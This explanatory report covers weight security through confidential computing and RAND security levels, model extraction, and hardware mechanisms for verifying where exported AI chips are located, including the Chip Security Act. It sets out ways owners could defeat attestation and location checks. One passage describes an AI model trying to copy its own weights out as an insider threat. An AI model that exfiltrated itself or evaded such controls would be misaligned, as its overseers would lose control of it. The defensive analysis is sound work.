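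Existing private-inference services prioritize protecting customer data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a product that protects prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds in production. These clouds are designed to keep a user's data inaccessible even to the company that provides the service.

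The same boundary can protect weights if the company decrypts them only inside it. A thief then has to break the protections that guard users' data. The post gives one person's forecast of about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private clouds by mid-2027, which shows that neither had done so when it appeared. Others are still working on the engineering too. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for serving language models on widely available TEEs, describes Anthropic's publication as a high-level design.

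### RAND's five security levels

Developers need a way to decide how much of this protection a model needs. For their RAND report on weight theft, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it asks of hardware and storage |
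|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, and software interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, and limits on output speed enforced by hardware |
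| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and formal verification of key hardware |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upwards, Nevo and colleagues no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because they expect states to hold many unpublished vulnerabilities. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the highest levels ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against any attacker to thinking no system could hinder the strongest states.

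According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report by Nevo and colleagues calls for a TEE that resists physical attacks, generates and stores the weights' key itself, and runs only audited and signed code. Current GPUs don't meet the physical requirement if it is taken literally, since NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Nevo and colleagues asked for confidential computing only "when available", and in mid-2024 they judged it not ready for production. They also said that SL5 was not yet possible. They recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules, but specialised for machine learning, as a way to reach SL5 while still serving customers.

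The most detailed work on SL5 since then comes from a non-profit group with members from AI developers, data centres and government. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the level's requirements. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A separate essay for IFP, a US think tank, by one of the RAND report's co-authors, proposes a national sprint towards SL5.

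In the draft, all systems with direct access to the weights sit inside "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building and on a network with no outside connection. The network supports training, research and internal use, so the draft gives no way to sell access to an SL5 model over the internet. Its demands on accelerators go well beyond those of current products:

- Weights should stay encrypted all the way into the accelerator, which should control access to its own memory. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE.
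- Tamper protection should cover the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the cores work on unencrypted weights.
- The accelerator should stop attackers from combining permitted operations to steal data. For example, one approved operation might copy weights into a buffer and another might send that buffer to the host.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible ways to address such combinations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the accelerator's firmware verify the whole sequence of tasks and removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. Alternatively, a developer could, without the chip maker's help, merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them leaks.

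The draft also limits how fast data can leave, using hardware that no software can override. Suppose a model's weights fill 1 TB and each token of output takes about four bytes. A system that produces 1,000 tokens per second for a developer's own researchers needs to send out 4 kilobytes per second. At that speed, copying the weights would take about eight years. A busier system that produces 100,000 tokens per second needs a limit 100 times higher, which cuts the time to 29 days. A thief who halved the size of the weights by reducing their numerical precision would halve both times.

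A limit on outgoing data works best for models with few users. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers will need other controls if a model is not much larger than its required output. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. The RAND report's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different kinds of service, because the limit's effectiveness depends on how much output a service must send relative to the size of its model.

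### Does confidential computing reduce weight theft?

The case for using confidential computing depends on four premises: thieves would reach the host, the trusted execution environment (TEE) would keep them out, the approved program wouldn't leak the weights, and nobody could get the key without passing attestation. If all four are true, thieves who take over a server get only encrypted data.

Thieves may get the weights without attacking the inference host. The 38 routes in the RAND report include bribery, extortion, supply-chain attacks and the theft of less secure copies. Nevo and colleagues warn that one such copy is enough, however good the other defences are. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops. Confidential computing would do little for a developer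 with such copies. Training and fine-tuning also need the weights, but the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only inference.

A rival might also settle for the developer's methods instead of the weights, and no TEE can stop staff from disclosing those in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that staff can give away some valuable techniques in a short conversation.

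The TEE itself can fail, as TEE.fail showed. With guarded servers and a list of trusted processors, it is reasonable to expect a TEE to stop most remote intruders, but much less reasonable to expect it to stop a state that can get an agent into the building.

The approved program may leak the model weights by accident. The loader interprets data from outsiders, and a bug there could let an attacker run commands inside the trusted execution environment. It also depends on large libraries such as PyTorch, which reviewers have to trust. Keeping the loader small helps, but a fast inference system needs a lot of GPU code that changes often. Anthropic's loader accepts new programs only with a valid signature, which shifts much of the risk to the people and systems that approve them.

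Insiders are therefore a serious problem. An engineer who can get malicious code approved doesn't need to break the TEE, because the key service will release the key to the engineer's program. Requiring several reviewers makes this harder, but a subtle flaw can look like an honest mistake, and an insider who controls the build server might avoid review. Nevo and colleagues cite the xz case of 2024, in which a trusted maintainer hid a back door in a compression library that many Linux systems use.

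The key policy has the same weakness, because anyone who can edit its list of approved programs can add their own. Moving the master key into a TEE removes the administrator's direct access, but someone still has to approve new versions of the loader. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations, so an attacker would have to recruit or deceive both.

### Copying a model through its answers

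A customer can try to copy a model without breaking any of these protections, either by working out some of the weights from the model's answers (model extraction) or by training another model to imitate those answers (distillation). For extraction, Nevo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For distillation, they cite Orca, a model that Microsoft researchers trained on explanations written by GPT-4.

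A TEE can't stop someone from copying a model through its answers, because the answers are supposed to leave the TEE. End-to-end encryption might make this copying harder to detect, since the developer can't read the prompts to look for suspicious patterns. Any such check would have to run inside the TEE. Anthropic has considered a similar design for safety, in which the loader would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

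Developers can limit how many questions each account may ask, as the RAND report recommends from SL3 upwards, but an attacker can open many accounts. Developers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which gives an imitator less to learn from. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that watermarks and similar techniques mostly help to identify a model after it has been stolen. Most of the RAND report's experts agreed that the feasibility of imitating a model from its answers was highly uncertain.

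Distillation is less damaging than the theft of a weight file because it produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, and the attacker has to pay for the original's answers and the training. A stolen weight file gives the attacker the original model at once, without the developer's restrictions. Confidential computing can still prevent the theft of weights, but developers can't count on it to keep competitors from catching up.

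### When the developer controls its own machines

Much of the design makes sense because the developer is using somebody else's servers. A developer with its own data centre owns the host, writes the loader and runs the key service, so the attestation report proves to the developer that its own machine is running its own program. An intruder with enough authority inside the company could change the host, the loader and the key service.

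A TEE still gives a company some protection against its own employees, because administrator rights on an inference server are no longer enough to read the weights. A thief has to change the approved code or the key policy, which gives other employees a chance to notice. Some of the RAND report's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. A TEE makes that more practical, since technicians can maintain the servers without access to readable weights.

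Confidential computing can also limit what an AI model is able to do. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and expect defences designed to stop states to largely work against it too. An AI agent with administrator rights on a host would face the same barrier as a human administrator, unless it could also get its code approved.

Outsiders could strengthen the arrangement. If customers' devices refuse to send data to any program that independent reviewers haven't seen, the developer can't quietly replace the loader without losing requests. Anthropic says it is also exploring having other parties check the trusted code and run their own key services. The developer could then no longer approve a leaky program alone. But it would depend on those parties to keep its service running, because a restarted server couldn't load the model until they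 released the key.

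## Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

Unlike a developer that invites outsiders to check its loader, the owner of an export-controlled chip may want a government's checks to fail. The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept supplying them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from detected smuggling.

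A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that verify or enforce compliance with rules about its use, could provide some of that information.

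### Four mechanisms

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the US think tank IAPS, found this method the most promising of those it compared. Location verification is the most mature of the four mechanisms, because recent GPUs already hold a suitable key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100.

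The regulator or manufacturer signs a usage licence that identifies a chip and limits its use, such as by setting an expiry date or a maximum amount of computation. The chip checks the signature when it starts, and it stops working or slows down once the licence runs out. A limit on computation is harder to evade than a date, because an owner might be able to stop or reset the chip's clock.

The best-known political supporter of usage licences is Bill Foster, a US congressman and former particle physicist. Before he co-sponsored the Chip Security Act in 2025, he wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Act doesn't require this, but Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require chips to verify their licences before connecting. Usage licences for AI accelerators are still a proposal, although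 the signature check is much like the one in secure boot.

Attestation of workloads would show what a chip has computed. The attestation reports that GPUs produce today identify the chip's firmware and settings, but not the customer's program. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one way to go further:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
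2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights at intervals.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and check that each one belongs to a declared run.
4. They repeat short stretches of the run to check that the declared code and data really produce those weights.

In the last step, inspectors have to decide how close a match must be, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different GPUs. The method is still at the research stage. A confidential virtual machine can already prove which program it started with, which would help, but a cheating owner could do the forbidden work outside it.

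The fourth mechanism, flexible on-chip enforcement, is usually called FlexHEG, after the 2025 proposal *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The proposal describes a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure that monitors the instructions and data reaching the accelerator, checks them against a set of rules, and blocks work that breaks the rules. The parties can later agree on new rules and install them without replacing the chip. This makes FlexHEG the most capable of the four mechanisms, but it is also the furthest from use because it needs new hardware and an enclosure that can cope with the heat and repairs of an AI server.

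### When the owner is the adversary

A cloud customer and a regulator dealing with a smuggled chip may rely on the same signed report, but the regulator's opponent can keep the chip in their own building indefinitely and controls its power, its network connection and all the software on the host.

The easiest way for a dishonest owner to avoid a location check is to unplug the network cable. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, in a repair workshop or behind a broken router, so the regulator needs a rule for chips that don't reply. It could ask for an inspection after a month without a reply. A usage licence doesn't need such a rule, because the chip stops working when nobody renews the licence. But it also stops working for an honest owner whose renewal is late.

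The owner can also feed the chip false information. A signature proves which chip signed a measurement, but not that the measurement is true. If software on the host measures the network delay and passes the result to the GPU to sign, the owner can change the number before the GPU signs it. The verifying server therefore has to measure the delay itself.

Extracting a chip's key, which earlier attacks on CPUs showed to be possible, defeats the check completely for that chip. This matters more if the attack is cheap to repeat on many chips. Suppose that opening a chip and reading its key costs $10,000. A smuggler with 5,000 chips would need $50 million, which might make the scheme unprofitable. But a firmware flaw that lets software read the key would cost about the same to exploit on 5,000 chips as on one, so regulators may have more to fear from firmware flaws than from physical attacks.

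Owners also decide when to install updates. Unlike a bank that wants flaws in its servers fixed quickly, a smuggler will want to keep a flaw that lets him fake a chip's location. The regulator therefore has to set a minimum firmware version and treat older versions as a failed check.

### Working out where a chip is

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the time between the challenge and the reply is t, and the chip needs at least p to produce its signature, the greatest possible distance is:

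distance = 200 km per millisecond × (t − p) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If signing takes almost no time, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delays.

Suppose a company has permission to keep its chips in Singapore, and the server is there too. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server, which rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, both more than 1,900 km away. The reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, since much of Malaysia and Indonesia is also within 1,000 km.

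Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers are 600 km apart and each gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of both. The two circles overlap in an area 200 km wide and about 530 km long. In practice, each server would send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only delay a signal.

The same principle makes the check hard to cheat. An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away, so no added delay can make a chip in Shanghai look as if it is in Singapore. Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help either, because the relay still has to send the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

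The check fails if the owner has copied the chip's key. A small computer in Singapore could then sign the challenges while the GPU runs in Shanghai. The check is also less accurate if p, the time allowed for signing, is set too high. If the server allows 5 milliseconds but the owner finds a way to sign in 1, the chip can be 400 km farther away than the calculation suggests.

A determined owner could also use radio instead of fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who wants a strict limit should use that figure.

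| Round trip, after subtracting signing time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 milliseconds | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1.4 milliseconds | 140 km | 210 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 19 milliseconds | 1,900 km | 2,850 km |

The choice makes no difference for Singapore at 10 milliseconds, but it matters more for a data centre in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, where even a 1.4-millisecond reply would satisfy only the fibre limit. The regulator would probably need a server close to the data centre, and a compliant owner with an ordinary internet connection might still fail the check.

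CSET estimates that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not neighbouring data centres.

### Comparing the ways to check

CSET compared five ways of locating a chip: physical inspection, video inspection, inspection of chips mailed in by their owners, inventory software, and geolocation. It judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and geolocation based on timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

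In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result is strong within the model, but nobody knows the true rate of smuggling or how many smugglers would defeat the timed-reply check. Tavenner also reports CSET's view that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement for following up suspicious cases.

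An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 10% of the chips in a data centre are missing, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the chance is about 26%. Small thefts are therefore much harder to find by sampling, whereas a timed check could cover every chip each day.

### What NVIDIA already offers

NVIDIA presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers that sends data about their GPUs to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese account of reporting by The Register, the data includes power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, and the GPU signs it with a certificate from the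 factory.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA did not give a start date for the requirement or list the chips covered.

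NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a number that no outsider has checked. This coverage shows that the software works at some scale, but it is weak evidence that the software catches smugglers, because customers who installed it before November did so voluntarily and a smuggler presumably wouldn't have.

The protection also depends on the generation of GPU. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but offers cryptographic attestation only on the two newer generations. Hopper includes the H100, which smugglers have moved in large numbers. The H100 can sign attestation reports, so the limitation may be in the software rather than the chip. NVIDIA also hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. An owner could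 falsify the network delay if the program on the customer's server measures it, but would have to steal a key to do so if NVIDIA's own servers time the replies.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the data centres, so its system doesn't have to withstand a hostile owner. The H100 demonstrations are closer to what a regulator needs, but their supporters mostly cite them as proof that the method works and don't report how it performed against someone trying to cheat.

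### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0.

The Senate later included the Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had approved all three for the final package, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval they needed. At that point, negotiators had not released the text of the package and Congress still had to vote on it. The package will probably pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill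 every year for the last half century.

Press accounts differ on whether the Act makes location checks compulsory. Asianet Newsable reports that it does, based on a press release from a House committee that supports the Act. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the version passed in March does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepts some of their existing security practices.

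The text of that version supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require, so it could demand timed replies from every exported chip or require only audits.

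A company's own statement may also be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. An attestation here is a company's formal statement, with no cryptography involved. It wouldn't meet CSET's criteria, because a smuggler can sign a false statement.

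The final version probably won't differ much, since Eastland's sources said the three bills had undergone minimal changes. She describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The Act therefore seems likely to leave the most important decision to the Commerce Department.

The March text gives the department a year after the Act becomes law to require a mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. The department would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more years in which it may require them. Stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until about four years after the Act becomes law, if ever. The commerce secretary could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

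Within the first year, the department would have to write a failure-reporting rule, which would determine what happens when a chip stops responding. Companies would tell BIS when a mechanism still couldn't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip was in an allowed place, and when there was evidence of tampering or a faked location.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or hide the ones he shouldn't have. The objection seems right. The sampling calculation above also works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will choose. The Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring audits at short notice.

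### Is it feasible, and would it help?

The Act's sponsors argue that the US can't enforce its export controls without knowing where its chips are. Companies that sell location technology agree. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* bases its case for the Act on the simple principle that any device connected to a network receives signals that reveal something about its location. GeoComply would benefit if the government required location checks.

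The chip industry has mostly opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that this demand is circular, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it.

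Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA took a different view in private. When he discussed the technical questions with the company's representatives, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster sponsors the Act, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

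NVIDIA's decision on 30 November to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence. A company wouldn't impose on its customers a tool it thought couldn't work, so it is hard to argue that software can't roughly locate recent GPUs. The claim that the method is untested is easier to defend, because no published test shows how well it resists an owner with money and expertise.

Critics also question whether knowing a chip's location is useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases. This is a serious limitation because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without importing any, but it is a reason to add rules on renting rather than ignore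 smuggling. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access came into force on 19 November 2026, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would give the department explicit authority over such access.

In a statement reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), NVIDIA argued that smuggling is too small to matter, calling the known diversion a drop in the ocean compared with the computing capacity China already has. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 450,000 chips, though NVIDIA was counting only the diversion that authorities and journalists had found.

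The commercial objection to tracking is that it would put foreign buyers off. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect it to discourage exports, and trade groups say Chinese chip makers would gain customers. The size of the effect will depend on what buyers think the mechanism can do besides report a location.

### Back doors, kill switches and privacy

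A timed reply shows that a particular chip is within some distance of a server. The server can't use the reply to read the chip's data or turn the chip off, so it is neither a back door, which gives someone secret access to a system, nor a kill switch, which lets someone disable a system remotely. According to Infobae, the Act would likewise let the US find a diverted chip but not disable it.

In August 2025 NVIDIA published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could attack. This is technically sound, because a usage licence needs a signing key, and anyone who stole the key could issue licences to smugglers. Anyone who broke into the system that renews licences could stop thousands of chips at once, including those in hospitals or power companies.

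A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain supposed back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. It didn't publish technical evidence of a back door, and NVIDIA denied there was one. China also has an interest in persuading its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation is weak evidence that the H20 has a back door.

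A suspicious buyer can't easily rule out a back door. Fleet Intelligence's program on the server is open source, so customers can read it, but the GPU's firmware is closed and only NVIDIA can sign updates to it. If NVIDIA published the firmware, or at least the part that answers location challenges, buyers could check that this part does nothing else.

It is also reasonable to worry that location checks will lead to stronger controls. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places, and Foster has wanted licences from the start. A foreign government might accept a location check today and still ask what a future US administration could do with the same hardware. If a trade dispute broke out after a country had built its public services on licensed chips, the US could threaten not to renew the licences, even if nobody had smuggled anything.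 Requiring signatures from several countries for a shutdown would reduce this risk, but it would let one of them protect a smuggler by refusing to sign.

Privacy depends on how much data the mechanism collects. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. Fleet Intelligence also collects power use and temperature, which show when a customer's GPUs are busy and perhaps what kind of work they are doing. An operator may want to share this data with NVIDIA for maintenance, but not with a government or a competitor. The March version of the Act also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record would help investigators but also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

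### Verifying international agreements

The same mechanisms might let countries check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. For example, the US and China might agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit format, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of the maximum size would keep about 29,000 of these GPUs busy for 100 days. An inspector could overlook a few hundred GPUs without missing such a run, which makes the task easier than tracking every chip.

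The inspectors would first need a list of chips and their locations. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department's record of exported chips should be compulsory because it could later serve as this list. Timed replies and random inspections could confirm that the chips on the list hadn't moved. The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, and workload attestation or FlexHEG could be used to verify this.

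Neither country would want to reveal its models or data to the other. With Shavit's fingerprints, a developer could withhold the details of a training run from inspectors unless a fingerprint needed explaining. Repeating part of the training would still require the weights and data, so it would have to take place in a facility that both countries trusted and that released only the result of the check.

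Each side would have to trust the mechanism itself, which is a harder problem. China is unlikely to accept reports signed by American chips with closed firmware, and the US would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. FlexHEG proposes an open design that all parties can inspect. They would also have to check that the factory built the chips to that design, perhaps by choosing some at random and taking them apart.

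In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification, so that an owner who disabled one might still get caught by another. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The separate devices are attractive because a country could build its own and wouldn't have to trust the other side's chip maker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

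Chips already in use would remain a problem even if all of this worked. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is roughly right and they are about as powerful as an H100, they could carry out about 15 maximum-size runs at once. No mechanism in new chips would detect these chips, so inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them, the electricity they use and the people who run them.

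## How each specialism carries over to AI accelerators

Specialists in CPU enclaves, server firmware or bank cards already know much of what it takes to protect an AI accelerator. But in each field they also learn an assumption that fails on a server full of GPUs. These assumptions fail because of closed firmware, fast links between chips, tight limits on performance overhead, and owners who may be the attackers.

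### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Enclave specialists are well placed to decide when an inference server may receive the key to a model's weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists three frauds that attestation has to expose. The host could run the workload unencrypted while claiming it is encrypted, change the code before loading it, or run a different program that imitates the right one. A dishonest AI host could try all three, and attestation is the remedy, as it is on an ordinary server.

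Enclave engineers' distrust of anything outside the measurement carries over too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's test of a system that summarises private messages on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The system loaded some configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used one to load malicious code while the attestation report stayed valid. A malicious hypervisor could also have forged the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present. By listing a fake device, it could have made the virtual machine give that device access to protected memory. An experienced enclave engineer would look for both mistakes, and neither involves the GPU.

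Specialists can't assume that a report on the virtual machine covers an AI server's whole computation, because most of the work happens on GPUs, whose firmware is not part of the virtual machine's measurement. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the auditors found that WhatsApp's system at first had no security checks on its GPUs. A team can easily miss this gap because a CPU report looks the same whether or not anyone has checked the GPU.

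Enclave specialists also have to learn where encryption slows a GPU down. NVIDIA advises giving the GPU more work in each submission, because every submission adds a fixed security overhead. An extra check at start-up adds almost no delay compared with one that runs at every step of text generation.

### Boot and management firmware

Firmware engineers can help attest a whole rack. NVIDIA documents how to request signed measurements from a rack's switch tray through its baseboard management controller. The request uses Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and SPDM, which also sets up a GPU's encrypted session. An engineer who has used these standards on ordinary servers could start quickly.

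Firmware engineers are used to being able to read or rebuild the code they are responsible for. With GPU firmware, they can check a signature and a hash but can't fix a bug themselves. For example, NVIDIA reports that with version 1.6.0 of the Hopper board's firmware, a GPU or switch was more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when the power was switched off and on. A reboot brought the device back. To a remote customer, a device lost to this bug would look much like one that somebody had removed.

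Updates need more planning as well. In August 2025, confidential mode on a B200 required specific versions of the board firmware, the host's kernel, the virtual machine's operating system and the verifier. An engineer who updates one of these may have to change the attestation policy at the same time.

A rack also has no single start-up chain, because many of its parts start from their own roots of trust. NVIDIA's engineers told the CC Summit that binding these parts into one trusted system was still an open problem. Suppose an attacker replaces a switch with a recording device that forwards any challenge to a genuine switch in another rack. The signature and firmware hash would be correct, but the data would pass through the recorder. To prevent this, the rack's report has to tie each part's identity to the link that carries the data.

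### Side-channel and fault research

Researchers still only partly understand what accelerator traffic reveals to a host that can't decrypt it, especially on the links between GPUs. Side-channel researchers can study this with their existing statistical methods, by recording many events, varying one input and testing whether the timing changes with it.

On a CPU, a researcher can usually run a program beside the victim's, read the performance counters and look up each instruction in a manual. But NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the GPU to one customer and turns the counters off, and the company doesn't document most of the registers. In the August 2025 release, the usual CUDA function for timing GPU operations also didn't work in confidential mode. NVIDIA says that FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for language models, now reads the GPU's global timer instead.

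Gu and colleagues had to do a lot of work because they had no manual. To read what the driver sent to the GPU, they decoded 1,588 types of command using codes from NVIDIA's development kit. NVIDIA's patents were hard to interpret because they describe the design in broad legal language.

Fault researchers can't attack exposed memory wires as they would on a circuit board, because HBM sits inside the GPU's package. They have to learn how the memory stacks connect to the processor, or cause faults from software. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips in the laboratory, but there is little public evidence on whether Rowhammer works against the HBM of a data-centre GPU. Careful tests on these GPUs would be useful even if no bits flipped.

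These researchers also have to weigh a defence's overhead differently. A smart card can perform dummy operations and take a few milliseconds longer without anyone minding, but a defence that cuts throughput by 5% across 10,000 GPUs loses the work of 500 of them. Gu and colleagues suggest constant-time handling or random noise to hide the size of the small transfers between the driver and the GPU's system processor. The overhead seems acceptable there, as they counted only 4,394 such transfers in the whole life of a virtual machine. Doing the same for every piece of work sent to the GPU would be much harder to justify.

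### Root-of-trust and chip design

Designers of roots of trust know how to store a secret in fuses, derive keys from it and keep later firmware from reading it. An accelerator needs all of this for its identity. It also needs encryption for its links and, ideally, its memory. The designers' sense of what is fast enough misleads them there, because a root of trust does most of its work at start-up, when a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter, while link encryption has to keep up with the data the whole time.

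NVIDIA gives the NVLink bandwidth of its Rubin platform as 3.6 TB per second. If that is the rate for one GPU, the arithmetic for AES, which works on blocks of 16 bytes, is as follows:

- Blocks to process: 3.6 trillion ÷ 16 = 225 billion per second.
- One engine that handles a block per clock cycle at 2 GHz: 2 billion per second.
- Engines needed: 225 ÷ 2, or about 113.

The real design may differ, but any design uses chip area and power that could have gone to computation. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says that Blackwell encrypts NVLink at or near full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18% loss of bandwidth in their B200 tests, so designers still have room to improve.

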